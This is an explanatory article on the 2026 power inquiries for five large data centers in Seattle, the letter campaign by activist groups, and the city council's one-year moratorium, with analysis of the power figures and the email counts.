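# The 2026 data center proposals in Seattle and the letter campaign for a moratorium

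## What happened between April and June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Seattle City Council voted 9–0 to stop taking permit applications for large new data centers for one year. Mayor Katie Wilson signed the moratorium on June 11. Two months earlier, residents had learned that four companies had asked Seattle City Light, the city-owned electric utility, about power for five large data centers. Before the vote, a letter campaign had sent the mayor and council roughly 100,000 emails.

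### From the first report to the mayor's signature

The Seattle Times broke the story on April 10 in Kim's *Five large data centers eyed for Seattle*, which reported that the five sites could together draw up to 369 megawatts, about a third of what the city uses on an average day. City Light had signed nondisclosure agreements and would not name the companies or the locations. None of the four companies had applied for service, and the utility expected them to take two or three months to decide whether to apply. According to Gizmodo, Wilson later told the Guardian that she first heard of the plans from the report. At least one council member, Debora Juarez, who chairs the committee overseeing City Light, seems to have known earlier. Council President Joy Hollingsworth said in April that Juarez had been working on the issue for three months, Krieg reported in *Seattle To Explore Moratorium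 On Data Centers* for the local outlet The Burner.

The letters began the following week. Three activist groups, including the climate organization 350 Seattle, shared an online form with their supporters on April 16, a date given in Krieg's *Seattle City Council Announces Data Center Moratorium*. KIRO 7's *Pushback swiftly grows against data center proposal in Seattle* then reported the figure that made the campaign known, more than 37,000 letters in about 30 hours.

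Those 37,000 letters date from mid-April, although some later accounts place them in early June, close to the council vote. KIRO 7's text says the Seattle Times story ran "last week", which fits only the week after April 10, and thirty hours from an April 16 launch ends on about April 17. By Saturday, April 18, the count had passed 54,000, according to Evan Sutton, an organizer with the activist group Troublemakers, in FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle mayor responds to growing concerns surrounding data center proposals*. Broadband Breakfast's *Seattle Mayor Considers Data Center Moratorium* (2026) repeated the 54,000 figure on April 24. Copies of the KIRO 7 page saved in June have no date, which may explain the error. The page's headline can also mislead, because it mentions one "proposal" when the companies had made five separate inquiries.

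Wilson responded while the emails were still arriving. The Burner received her statement on Friday, April 17, and she posted it on Facebook on April 18, the date most coverage gives. She wrote that the city had not authorized or permitted any new data centers and that her staff was looking at long-term policies that might include a moratorium. Council members Eddie Lin and Alexis Mercedes Rinck had already said they were exploring one.

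On April 30 Lin, Juarez and Hollingsworth announced a bill for a 365-day moratorium on data centers. Seattle City Council's *Councilmembers introducing moratorium on data centers in Seattle* also describes a resolution asking city departments to study how large data centers would affect the grid, water use, rates and public health. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle told Krieg that the council had moved "much faster than council normally moves".

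The Land Use and Sustainability Committee discussed data centers on May 11 without taking a vote, according to the agenda summary in tldrgov's *Land Use and Sustainability Committee* (2026). Axios' *Seattle weighs pause on large data centers* (2026) quotes Lin telling colleagues that he did not foresee "a permanent ban on all data centers". The council introduced the bill on May 19. At two committee meetings the next day, residents raised concerns about utility bills, water and AI itself. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported their comments alongside a March Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own area.

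The land use committee approved an amended bill 5–0 on June 3, according to Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127447* (2026). Three Amazon employees had asked the committee that day for tighter regulation. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Big Tech is desperate’* that one of them, the software engineer Patrick Schloesser, contrasted his employer's reported $200 billion in capital spending with its 30,000 layoffs. More than 50 people testified at the full council on June 9, and GeekWire found none who spoke in favor of data centers. Many wanted a permanent ban. Because the council had declared an emergency, the ordinance took effect when Wilson signed it on June 11. Seattle joined Minneapolis, Denver and other large cities that had halted such projects.

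### What a data center does, and why AI calls for bigger ones

Most people use data centers every day without seeing one. ProPublica notes that internet searches, photos stored in the cloud and streamed video all depend on them. A data center holds rows of servers, the computers that do this work, along with storage drives and network equipment. The servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which cooling systems remove. Batteries and backup generators supply power when the grid fails.

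Seattle has about 30 data centers, all small compared with those in the new inquiries. Some are co-location data centers, whose operators rent space or servers to many customers. Lin defended the bill in Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* by saying that 911 call centers, hospitals and universities rely on co-location data centers. The council therefore needed a rule that distinguished data centers by size, because the city needed the smaller ones.

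AI requires computing on a larger scale because training a large model keeps thousands of specialized chips busy for weeks or months, and answering users' requests afterwards takes more chips for as long as people use the model. The council's April announcement cites an estimate by the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, that data centers consumed 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's total and more than forty times what Seattle uses in a year. Consumption had grown 12 percent a year over the previous five years, a rate that doubles it about every six years. Spending has risen even faster. Rogelberg puts AI infrastructure spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet at $700 billion in 2026.

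For years, developers built data centers where land and electricity were cheap, in places such as Quincy in central Washington and Umatilla in Oregon. Many of those markets no longer have enough power for new grid connections. Pat Lynch, who leads the data center team at the real estate firm CBRE, told Kim that availability was now "equally as important" as cost. According to GeekWire, developers are therefore turning to cities that have their own utility resources. Seattle is expensive, but it is one of the few large cities that do.

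### A utility that belongs to the city

Seattle City Light is a city department that sells electricity to homes and businesses without making a profit for shareholders. It owns dams on the Skagit and Pend Oreille rivers, which generate more power than its customers need in wet years. The city council sets its rates by ordinance, whereas a state commission normally approves a private utility's rates and a city council has little say. The same committee that considered the data center resolution on May 20 and June 3 took up City Light's new retail rates in the following weeks, according to the agendas in Seattle Channel's *2026/2027 Parks and City Light Committee* (2026). The mayor's office reviews the contract terms that the utility drafts for its largest customers.

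The letter writers could appeal to officials who answer to Seattle voters and also control City Light, the publicly owned utility that would have to supply the power. Public ownership also exposes residents to losses, because City Light has no investors to absorb them. If a new customer pays less than it costs to serve, the other customers have to make up the difference.

Although the city owns City Light, the utility treated the inquiries as confidential business matters, as utilities commonly do. Its staff were estimating the cost of connecting the sites before the public knew about the inquiries.

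### Megawatts and megavolt-amperes

A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which equipment uses electricity. Seattle uses about 1,100 MW on average. Some coverage of the Seattle dispute uses the phrase "megawatts per day", which has no clear meaning because a megawatt is already a rate. A group of sites drawing a combined 369 MW around the clock would use 8,856 megawatt-hours of energy in a day.

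A megavolt-ampere (MVA) measures electrical capacity: voltage multiplied by current. On the grid both rise and fall many times a second, and some equipment pulls them slightly out of step with each other. Part of the current then does no useful work, but the wires and transformers still have to carry it. Engineers therefore size that equipment in MVA and convert with a number between 0 and 1, the power factor:

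MW = MVA × power factor

The moratorium's threshold of 20 MVA is a little under 20 MW in practice, because most large equipment has a power factor close to 1. At a power factor of 0.95, for example, a 20 MVA connection delivers 19 MW. The five inquiries averaged about 74 MW each.

Comparisons with homes are less reliable. The council equates 369 MW with about 300,000 homes, or 1.2 kilowatts per home. Seattle City Light's *Getting Ahead of Data Center Power Demands* (2026) equates 10 MVA with about 2,000 homes, or about 5 kilowatts per home. The council's figure is probably based on average household use, and the utility's on household use at the busiest hour. Either basis is defensible, but comparing the two figures directly introduces an error of a factor of four.

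### Land use law and the power supply

Seattle could influence the companies both as a government that issues building permits and as the owner of the utility they needed, though the two roles cover different areas.

The moratorium is based on land use law, which lets the council act quickly and forbid a building outright, but only inside the city limits. City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026) applies "in all zones in the city" and stops officials from accepting or approving applications for data centers above the threshold.

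Jenn Strang, a City Light spokesperson, said in South Seattle Emerald's *The Roundup* (2026) that the companies were looking at SoDo, an industrial district south of downtown, and at Boulevard Park and Tukwila, which are outside the city. Two companies had withdrawn by late May. *Seattle Advances Data Center Moratorium, Amid Public Backlash* (Sundberg, 2026) reported that two of the three remaining projects were in SoDo and one was in Tukwila. A Seattle building moratorium would not apply to the Tukwila project.

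City Light's contracts and rates also apply outside Seattle, because the utility serves parts of Burien, Tukwila, SeaTac, Shoreline, Lake Forest Park, Renton and Normandy Park, along with some unincorporated land in King County. A large customer in any of these places has to accept City Light's terms, which set what it pays, which equipment it finances and when its power starts. The terms do not ban data centers, so a developer that met them could still build in Tukwila if Tukwila gave it a permit.

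City Light had begun rewriting its terms for large customers before the April report appeared, but the new policy took effect in July, a month after the moratorium. The policy starts at 10 MVA, a lower threshold than the moratorium's, so a 15 MVA data center in Seattle could apply for a building permit during the moratorium but would have to buy its power under the stricter contract.

Neither power applies farther away. Joe Nguyen, who heads the Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce, told Axios that the city's policies therefore risked being "more symbolic than they are functional", because the projects could move elsewhere and use just as much electricity. That is hard to dispute as a claim about total electricity demand. It is a weaker objection to the council's stated aim of protecting City Light's customers and Seattle's neighborhoods, because a data center's location matters to them.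 The organizers shared part of Nguyen's worry. Lauren Redfield of the Seattle chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America told KIRO 7 in April that she did not want the facilities to go up just outside the city limits instead, where they would still affect people in the rest of King County. The group 350 Seattle was interested in a county-wide ordinance by May.

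## The five requests for power

In the inquiries that became public in April 2026, four companies asked City Light whether it could deliver tens of megawatts to particular sites and roughly what the connections would cost. A developer needs those answers before it commits money to a building, and it can still drop the project after getting them.

### From inquiry to application

Seattle City Light's customers normally begin with a consultation. The utility's *Early Design Guidance Consultations* describes a 45-minute meeting where staff discuss possible electrical designs, the limits of the local system and the requirements for service. Customers should request the meeting before applying for a connection, and the utility can change its guidance until they submit a formal application.

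To request power for a large data center, a developer tells the utility where it wants to build and the most power the site would ever draw. In these cases, City Light signed nondisclosure agreements with the companies, and its engineers then began a cluster study, which examines several requests together. Andy Strong, the City Light officer in charge of engineering and project delivery, described the study in KIRO 7's *Seattle AI data center boom could strain power supply, raise rates* as a planning exercise that shows developers how the utility might supply their sites and gives them "a very rough idea" of the cost.

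Engineers have reason to study such requests as a group. Suppose a substation has 100 MW to spare and two developers each want 60 MW from it. Each request would fit if studied separately, but the substation could not serve both. If one developer withdraws, the remaining sites may also need less new equipment or have to split its cost among fewer customers.

The developers then receive a cost estimate. City Light had sent the companies estimates for the necessary grid upgrades by the time Kim reported the story on April 10. About a week later, Strong said the cluster study was still under way and called the designs "very preliminary, very speculative", so the first estimates were probably rough. After receiving an estimate, each company had to decide whether to apply for service. Applying would also bring it under the contract terms that City Light was rewriting.

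None of the companies had applied when the news broke, and at the start of May Broadband Breakfast's *Seattle Considers 365-Day Data Center Moratorium* still reported no formal service requests or commitments to build. FOX 13 Seattle's *Who pays for AI?* added that any project would probably take years to complete. Mayor Wilson was therefore correct that the city had permitted no new data centers, but this offered little reassurance about future ones because the companies had not yet reached the point of needing permits.

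Utilities receive inquiries like these fairly often. The Daily Herald reported that the public utility district in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has averaged four a year from large customers over the past five years, ranging from 3.5 to 150 MW. Receiving five at once in one small area puts more strain on a utility's staff. "We only have so many engineers," Strong told Kim, and he expected the data centers to affect the utility's work for its existing customers.

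### What the nondisclosure agreements hid

In April, the agreements kept the companies' names and proposed locations from the public. The number of sites and their combined demand still became public, so the first report could give a total of 369 MW without naming the companies. The letter campaign's web page also complained that residents did not know "what kind of power they hope to get", as Krieg quotes in *Seattle Bans Construction Of New Large Scale Data Centers*. The kind of power matters because a data center can buy hydropower, buy from the wholesale market or burn gas on site.

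City Light said it withheld the names and locations because it had signed the agreements. That explains why its staff could not answer a reporter's questions, but not why a public utility agreed to secrecy. Developers generally want confidentiality so that landowners don't raise their prices for a large buyer and competitors don't learn where a company plans to expand. City Light may have accepted that argument, but it has not made it publicly.

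The missing locations probably hindered residents more, because a site's address determines which city issues its permits and who lives next to it. In April, people were asking Seattle for a moratorium without knowing how many of the five sites it would cover. Sundberg reported that the exact addresses were still secret on May 20, when Ben Jones of 350 Seattle complained to council members that the public had learned of the requests only from a newspaper.

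The mayor, too, first heard of the requests from the newspaper, although City Light is one of her departments. It is unclear whether the agreements stopped the utility's staff from briefing her or whether the staff thought the requests too tentative to mention. She would probably have heard soon anyway, because the utility was about to send her office the new contract terms it had drafted in response.

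About a week after the first report, Strong gave KIRO Newsradio three of the companies' names, which had been secret until then. It is unclear what had changed, though the companies may have consented.

### The companies behind the requests

Strong named Prologis, Equinix and Sabey. Prologis, based in San Francisco, is a real estate investment trust that mainly owns warehouses. According to Miller (2026), in *$220M data-center plan emerges in Duwamish area*, it holds a lot of industrial property around Seattle, some of it yard space or old buildings ready for redevelopment. Data centers are its growing second business. The Registry, a real estate news site, put Prologis's data center construction starts at $2.1 billion and its power pipeline, the electrical capacity it is lining up for future projects, at 5.8 gigawatts. The site also reported that Prologis considers Seattle its weakest warehouse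 market, which would give it a reason to find other uses for its land there.

Equinix is a digital infrastructure company based in Redwood City, California. Its clients include Amazon Web Services. Sabey is a family-run company based in Tukwila, just south of Seattle. It develops, owns and operates multi-tenant data centers, most of which are around Quincy. Miller could not tell from the city's statements whether the three were working together or separately.

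The fourth company canceled within a week of the first report, and neither it nor City Light has made its name public. Strong said it was not Microsoft. Microsoft and Amazon both told The Seattle Times that they were not the company, according to the newspaper's story, which Government Technology republished as *Data Center Developers Pull Seattle Plans Amid Opposition*.

Those denials establish only that neither Amazon nor Microsoft was the company that canceled. Either may have discussed renting space in one of the five buildings, and Strong himself said that the unnamed company might have been working with Microsoft without his knowing. Prologis, Equinix and Sabey all build for other companies' use, so a technology firm could have ended up as the main user of a Seattle site without ever approaching City Light. GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI* notes that neither Amazon nor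 Microsoft runs its own data center in the city. Amazon's data centers in the region are mostly in Oregon, and Microsoft's are mostly in Quincy.

The five proposed facilities are commonly described as "AI data centers", which is plausible but unconfirmed. Their size and timing suggest AI, but none of the developers had announced a tenant, and such buildings can also hold ordinary cloud computing.

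### How large the requests were

The total power requested fell twice in three weeks, which is why totals differ across the news coverage. The table compares each total with the city's average use of 1,100 MW and with its peak, which is up to 2,000 MW according to Krieg (2026) in *Seattle’s Historic Moratorium Didn’t Stop This Data Center*.

| Date | Companies | Sites | Combined maximum demand | Share of average use | Share of peak use |
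|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 10 | 4 | 5 | 369 MW | 34% | 18% |
| Mid-April, after the unnamed company canceled | 3 | 4 | 317 MW | 29% | 16% |
| April 30, after Sabey withdrew | 2 | 3 | 249 MW | 23% | 12% |

Neither City Light nor the developers published a size for every site, but the missing sizes can be calculated from the reported figures. The unnamed company's project accounted for the first drop, of 52 MW. FOX 13 Seattle reported that the four remaining projects ranged from 54 to 120 MW. Sabey had asked for 68 MW, so the other project must have been 75 MW to bring the total to 317 MW. The requests for the three sites left after April 30 were therefore for 54, 75 and 120 MW. It is not public which of these sites belonged to Equinix and which to Prologis.

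Even the smallest request was for far more power than any existing data center in Seattle used. Kim reported that the five sites at full capacity could use nearly ten times as much power as the city's 30 existing data centers combined. That works out to a little over 1 MW for the average existing data center, compared with 74 MW for the average request. The campaign told supporters on its web page that the new sites would need 30 times more energy than existing local facilities. It may have mistaken the number of existing data centers, 30, for the multiple.

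The most quoted figure, that the sites would use a third of the city's power, compares the data centers' maximum demand of 369 MW with the city's average demand. That maximum is 18 percent of the city's peak demand. The peak matters for the grid's equipment, because wires and transformers have to carry the load in the busiest hour of the year. For the amount of energy City Light would have to generate or buy over a year, the relevant comparison is between the city's average demand and the data centers' average demand, which would be lower than 369 MW.

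The sites' average use would be lower than their maximum, but it is hard to say in advance by how much. Kim noted that customers rarely operate at their maximum load. A developer asks for enough power to run a full building with its cooling working hardest, and it may take years to find tenants for all the space. Companies also request extra power because getting more from a utility later is slow. But data centers run day and night, so their average use is closer to their maximum than an office building's. As an illustration, if the five sites averaged 70 percent of their maximum, they would use 258 MW, or 23 percent of what Seattle uses now.

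That calculation still assumes that the companies build everything they asked about. A fuller estimate multiplies three numbers:

likely average demand = maximum demand × share built × average use as a share of maximum

If the companies built half the capacity and ran it at 70 percent, they would draw about 129 MW, close to 12 percent of the city's average use. City Light could not safely plan around a middle figure like this, because demand arrives a whole building at a time and the utility has to be ready whether or not a 120 MW project goes ahead. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) quotes the energy research group RMI as saying that data centers carry "perhaps the highest forecast uncertainty" of any large use of electricity.

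### The sites, and what became of the last three requests

Strong said all three named companies were interested in the southernmost part of City Light's territory. Sabey wanted the power for its existing campus in Tukwila. In late May, Equinix and Prologis were still considering three projects, two in SoDo and one in Tukwila.

The remaining site, for the unnamed company's canceled project, may have been in Boulevard Park, an area next to Tukwila that City Light's spokesperson Jenn Strang had also mentioned. Or two accounts may have placed the same site differently, one in Boulevard Park and the other in Tukwila. Either way, at least two of the five were outside Seattle, although Krieg and some other reporters placed all of them within the city limits.

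Sundberg's May 26 report is the latest to give a specific status for the three remaining requests. Neither Equinix nor Prologis appears to have announced since then that it has applied for service or given up. In April, City Light had mentioned a timeframe of two or three months, so their decisions were due by about early July. The moratorium and the utility's new contract terms both took effect around then, and either could have led a developer to delay its decision.

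The moratorium prevents both developers from filing projects near the size they requested at the two SoDo sites, though not at the one in Tukwila, until June 2027 unless the council changes it. The smallest of the three requests is 54 MW, well over twice the threshold of 20 MVA.

Two other data centers entered Seattle's permit process before the moratorium, one at 3625 First Avenue South in SoDo and one at 301 Virginia Street downtown. Neither has a confirmed connection to the five requests. The SoDo address may fit the southern area that Strong described, but Miller (2026) reported in June, in *Duwamish area data center plan doubles in size*, that the company proposing that project is the landowner, Carlyle Group. The downtown site is far from that area.

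### Why two companies withdrew

The Seattle Times reported that the two developers had pulled out "following a flood of backlash". That order is roughly right for Sabey but doubtful for the unnamed company.

The unnamed company canceled within a week of the April 10 story, and the letter campaign started on April 16. The company had therefore seen at most a day or so of emails before City Light disclosed the cancellation, and it may have seen none. It could have disliked the publicity. But it had also just received a cost estimate for its grid connection, and Strong had said that the new contract terms would likely require data centers to find power from outside the city's supply. Either the connection cost or the power requirement would be reason enough to drop a project, but the company has never explained its decision.

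Sabey had more time to notice the opposition before it announced its withdrawal on April 30. By then, the emails had passed 54,000 and the moratorium bill was about to become public. Sabey told The Seattle Times that it knew about the discussions in Seattle but that "internal design constraints" had made the project impractical. It also said the project lacked "a clear path forward", which could refer to engineering, cost or politics.

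Sabey's explanation is credible, though it deserves some caution because a company has little to gain by telling its opponents that they beat it. Sabey's campus is in Tukwila, where a Seattle moratorium would not have applied, so the proposed ban gave Sabey less reason to leave than it gave a developer in SoDo. Sabey did face the prospect of stricter contract terms in Tukwila. Public anger may have made the city more determined to adopt them, but City Light had started drafting them before the public knew about the requests.

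Projects like these also often fail without any opposition. Market analysts told Kim that data center operators propose many more projects than they build, probably because they are looking for the best terms. One city can be a small part of a developer's plans. Equinix held at least one of the three remaining sites, so Prologis could have wanted at most 195 MW in the Seattle area, less than 4 percent of its power pipeline. When companies make inquiries on that scale, the loss of two requests out of five needs no special explanation.

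Elsewhere, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data center projects in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal count that Sundberg cites. In Seattle, the letters may have added to Sabey's doubts, but there is little evidence that they drove out either company. Equinix and Prologis, the two developers with the most to lose from a Seattle moratorium, were still considering all three of their projects in late May, after the campaign had sent more than 93,000 emails.

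## Who organized the opposition and how the letter campaign worked

Three activist groups organized the emails: 350 Seattle, the local chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America (Seattle DSA) and Troublemakers. They launched their online form on April 16, six days after The Seattle Times reported the inquiries. They could move quickly because they had been holding public meetings about AI and data centers since November 2025 and had spent the winter supporting state bills, most of which failed.

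### The groups and their organizers

350 Seattle is a climate group named for 350 parts per million, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air that some climate scientists regard as a safe upper limit. It depends partly on members and donations, and money was tight before the campaign. According to its *december 25 newsletter* (2025), the group raised over $5,000 on Giving Tuesday, the annual day of charity appeals, and needed more because foundations were moving away from funding groups like it. Ben Jones, its digital and communications director, spoke for the campaign in much of the coverage and gave the most exact count of the letters.

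Evan Sutton sits on the core committee of Troublemakers and runs a popular Instagram account. He told Sundberg that he would rather shut down the hyperscalers (the companies with the largest data centers) everywhere. He would still count a pause followed by strong standards as "a significant win".

Lauren Redfield co-chairs the eco-socialism working group in the Seattle chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America, the country's largest socialist organization. Before the Seattle proposals, she had worked with people in Walla Walla, Wenatchee and other places where developers had proposed or built data centers, KIRO 7 reported. She called a moratorium "the baseline" of what the groups wanted.

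All three groups objected to more than the load on the city's grid. *Data Center Resistance*, 350 Seattle's web page for its continuing project, lists mass surveillance, layoffs, intellectual property theft and dirty energy among the things it opposes. Jones said that people see data centers as "the bridge to AI" and are unhappy with AI itself. Opponents could ask a city council to refuse a data center, which needs a permit and a power connection, but no council can vote on whether companies develop AI.

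### Public forums and a failed state bill

Seattle DSA, Troublemakers, and 350 Seattle held the first of three People's Forums on AI on November 19, 2025, at a Seattle church, with a potluck. In their invitation, *AI People's Forum*, they asked who decides how data centers use water and energy, and who bears the costs. The second *AI People's Forum*, on December 8, was about labor and control. The third *AI People's Forum*, on February 2, took place during the state legislative session, and its agenda included building support for laws to limit harm from AI and data centers. Participants could also discuss workplace action and how to use fewer of the big technology companies' products. The hosts welcomed people with different opinions about AI but told them that the aim was to "push back".

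Washington AI Resistance (WA-AIR), a statewide network, grew out of these forums. Besides the three founding groups, it includes the Oil and Gas Action Network. In early 2026, its members supported bills in the state legislature to regulate AI and data centers. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that technology lobbyists weakened most of those bills before they failed.

The broadest data center bill of the session was House Bill 2515, sponsored by Representative Beth Doglio of Olympia. It would have made data centers pay their own grid costs, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Operators would also have had to adopt plans for cutting their electricity use when the grid runs short and publish sustainability reports. The bill died in March without reaching a vote on the Senate floor. Council member Debora Juarez later said that her office had tracked nine state bills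 on AI and data centers and that only one had passed. She may have meant Senator Noel Frame's bill to repeal some of the industry's tax incentives. Governor Bob Ferguson signed that bill in April. The Data Center Coalition, an industry lobbying group, had urged him to veto it, arguing that data centers brought in $1.8 billion in state and local taxes in 2023.

Davis Wright Tremaine expected the governor's data center workgroup to draft a new bill, but not before 2027. When the Seattle inquiries became public on April 10, the activists had no state law to rely on and no prospect of one that year, but they were already organized and had no other immediate work. Redfield told Common Dreams that the groups' partnerships and email lists "existed before we needed them to."

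The three groups had already done most of the work of finding supporters, agreeing on a demand and learning who in city government could meet it. Their supporter lists alone can't explain the response, though, because the same network had failed to get its bills through the legislature a few weeks earlier. By April, the threat had become a definite number of large buildings in or near people's own city, and one newspaper figure, a third of Seattle's electricity, was easy to repeat. The decision also belonged to ten city officials, whereas in Olympia most legislators represent other places and a bill can die without a recorded vote.

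### The form

The campaign ran on Action Network, an online service that activist groups use for petitions, events and mass emails. On a typical letter page, the organizer writes a message and chooses which officials will receive it. A supporter spends about a minute entering a name and contact details, and the service emails the message under the supporter's name. The organizer usually keeps the contact details, so the campaign can later invite supporters to a hearing.

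350 Seattle's *No New Data Centers in Seattle*, the page behind the Seattle emails, names "Ben J" as its creator, almost certainly Jones. It opens with the Seattle Times story and then lists concerns about electricity rates, emissions, water, grid stability and the nondisclosure agreements. The page requests a moratorium, which is temporary, but it also requests that the council and mayor refuse the five data centers and "any future ones", which amounts to a permanent ban. Neither request has a size limit, so both would have covered the small data centers that hospitals and 911 call centers use.

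The campaign's headline claim was that the new sites would need 30 times the energy of existing local data centers. This was wrong, as Kim's reporting put the ratio at nearly ten. The figure is also wrong for one new data center compared with one existing one, since that ratio is about 60. In April, Krieg quoted the claim without correcting it, and The Burner repeated it in June. A correct figure of ten times would probably have worried people nearly as much.

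The form also described the projects as more advanced than they were. According to the form, four companies "want to build" the data centers, but the companies had only asked about power, and one was dropping out around the time the form went online. Jones was open, however, about how little the public knew.

Sutton publicized the issue with a TikTok video prompted by the newspaper story. The video had more than 32,000 views by April 18, FOX 13 Seattle reported. He argued that companies wanted Seattle's cheap hydropower, that electricity bills had risen sharply wherever they built, and that drought was making the hydropower less reliable. It is unknown how many viewers then filled in the form. Supporters of the three groups were also receiving the form by email, and they were probably more likely to use it than someone who came across a video.

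On April 18, Sutton said he thought council members Eddie Lin and Alexis Mercedes Rinck had announced "two days ago" that they were exploring a moratorium. That would be the day the form launched, so they may have been responding mainly to the news story. Juarez had already been working on data centers since about January. The emails better explain how quickly the council moved later. Jones told Sundberg that the organizers had "heard over and over again" that the quantity of public input was motivating council members, and the Seattle City Council credited "immense public outcry" in June.

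### The coalition letter and the hearings

On May 19, the day the council introduced the moratorium bill, a coalition sent council members a letter supporting it. Food & Water Watch's *25+ Groups Call on City Council To Pass Data Center Moratorium* (2026) names five organizers: the three Seattle groups, the People's Tech Project and Food & Water Watch, a national environmental organization. The announcement puts the number of signers at 26, but the letter posted by Food & Water Watch (2026) lists 27, possibly because one group signed late.

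By June 9 the letter had more than 50 signatures, according to Common Dreams. The signers with the most obvious influence at City Hall were the Seattle Education Association (the teachers' union) and UNITE HERE Local 8 (a hospitality workers' union). The Washington Working Families Party and several local chapters of Indivisible, a national network of progressive groups, also signed. So did 350 Yakima Climate Action, from the other side of the Cascades, and some organizations with no evident connection to energy policy, including Strippers Are Workers and a consignment shop.

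The signers claimed to collectively represent "tens of thousands of Seattle residents." This is plausible given the size of the unions, but an organization can sign a letter without asking its members, and some people belong to several of the groups. While an email campaign can show how many messages people will send, the coalition's letter showed council members which organizations had signed on to the demand. Some of those organizations endorse candidates and send volunteers to their campaigns.

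The letter was also more moderate than the form. It asked for a moratorium so that the city could consider "under what circumstances, if any," new data centers would do Seattle more good than harm. That wording allowed the city to approve data centers later, and it resembled the council members' description of the pause as time to write rules. A union with members in construction or technology could probably sign the letter more easily than a demand for a permanent ban.

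The organizers and their supporters then spoke at the hearings. Sutton and Jones testified on May 20. Other speakers that day included an electrical engineer who specializes in power and a board member of the Georgetown Business Association, which represents businesses in an industrial neighborhood south of SoDo. Before the final vote, one speaker told the council, "We're not a company town." Rinck said on June 9 that she had heard impassioned opposition at every committee meeting on the moratorium.

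People choose whether to attend a hearing, so those who come are not a representative sample of the city, and neither are the people who sent emails. But attending takes an afternoon, compared with a minute to send an email, and speakers can raise points the organizers didn't write. The engineer's warning about the grid and the business association member's doubts about jobs gave council members arguments they could not have found by counting emails.

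### What the letter counts measure

News organizations and the campaign published at least seven totals between April and the months after the vote. Each is cumulative.

| Date | Total | Reported by | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| About April 17 | More than 37,000 | KIRO 7 | Not stated |
| April 18 | More than 54,000 | FOX 13 Seattle | Sutton |
| April 21 | More than 60,000 | Krieg | Not stated |
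| After April 30 | More than 85,000 | The Burner | Not stated |
| May 20 | 93,270 | Sundberg | Jones |
| June 9 | More than 98,000 | Common Dreams | Not stated |
| After the vote | More than 100,000 | 350 Seattle | 350 Seattle |

The figure of 85,000 is lower than the June totals because it is older, and the totals never fall from one date to the next. The Burner gave the figure in a report on the announcement of the moratorium bill, before the council had voted.

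More than half of the emails had arrived by the third day, including 37,000 in about the first 30 hours. The campaign added about 1,150 a day between April 21 and May 20, but only about 240 a day over the next 20 days, as the bill went through its committee vote and on to the full council. Online campaigns normally slow down this way because the people on the organizers' lists respond first, so the later totals are weak evidence of whether concern was still growing in May and June.

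The number of people behind the emails is much less certain. The form was aimed at the mayor and the nine members of the city council. If each submission sent a separate email to all ten officials, and the campaign counted every email, the 98,000 emails came from about 9,800 submissions. If the campaign counted each submission once, there were 98,000 submissions. Either way, the number of people would be lower if anyone used the form more than once. Neither the organizers nor the city appears to have said publicly how the campaign counted the emails.

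Two weak clues favor the smaller number. The only exact count, 93,270, is a multiple of ten, as it would have to be if every submission produced ten emails. But one number in ten ends in zero anyway, and Jones may have rounded. The size of the audience also points to the smaller number. By April 18 the campaign had counted 54,000 emails, while Sutton's video had 32,000 views, and usually only a small share of viewers act on a video. If 54,000 people had sent those emails, the groups' mailing lists and news coverage would have had to supply most of the senders who didn't come from the video. That makes 5,400 senders more plausible, though a large enough mailing list could account for the higher number.

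Common Dreams wrote that "over 98,000 concerned residents" had sent letters, which goes further than the evidence. Seattle has about 800,000 people, so that would be about one resident in eight, including children. The campaign also had good reason to welcome emails from Tukwila, Burien and other places outside the city that City Light serves, and some of the senders probably lived there. An editor's note discloses that Olivia Rosane, who wrote the story, belongs to WA-AIR, Seattle DSA and 350 Seattle. Her membership probably helped her get the most detailed account of how the groups organized. It is also a reason to be careful with her description of the campaign's size, particularly as Jones had spoken of emails to Sundberg.

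Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that activist groups had sent the same emails, which understates the role of the people who filled in the form. Broadband Breakfast described an online campaign that "generated" more than 54,000 emails, the most accurate of the three descriptions.

Every letter total with a named source came from an organizer. Neither Wilson, who mentioned "intense public alarm" in April, nor the council, in its June announcement, gave a number. The closest thing to an official count is Jones's statement that the council told him it had received more comments about data centers than about all other issues combined during this council's term. If that is right, the volume was exceptional for this council, however many copies each submission produced. Washington generally treats emails to city officials as public records, so the city could establish how many people wrote by counting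 the distinct senders.

Even the low estimate of about 9,800 people is a large response for a city council, nearly 200 times the 50 or so who testified on June 9. It would show that the groups could mobilize many committed people within days, whereas 98,000 would suggest something close to a mass movement in a city of Seattle's size.

### What the polls add

The emails also don't show what people who didn't write thought. Several polls suggest many Americans share the campaign's concerns, but the polls are all national. Seven in ten respondents to Gallup's March survey, taken before the Seattle story broke, opposed a local AI data center. Rogelberg reports that nearly half of all respondents were strongly opposed. Sundberg cites an Economist/YouGov poll from May in which 71 percent thought AI was "moving too fast".

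A later survey of nearly 7,000 Americans by Milltown Partners, a firm that advises AI labs and technology startups, found a more divided public. Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* reported in July that 38 percent of respondents would support a data center near their home and 34 percent would oppose it, but 49 percent favored a moratorium and 16 percent opposed one.

Gallup found about twice as much local opposition as Milltown Partners did. The wording may explain part of the gap, since Gallup asked specifically about data centers for AI, which people may like less than data centers in general. The answer options may explain more of it, since 28 percent of Milltown Partners' respondents neither supported nor opposed a data center near home, and some of them might have opposed it if pushed to choose. The firm's clients have an interest in results favorable to data centers,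 so its finding of three-to-one support for a moratorium is more persuasive than its finding on local opposition.

The polls support the campaign's demand for a pause better than the permanent ban requested in the form. Opinion in Seattle could differ from national opinion in either direction, because the city has many technology workers, whose jobs may depend on AI, and many liberal voters like those in the groups that signed the coalition letter. Monterey Park, California, a city of about 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted on a permanent ban in early June, and 86 percent of the votes favored it. No comparable poll or vote appears to exist for Seattle.

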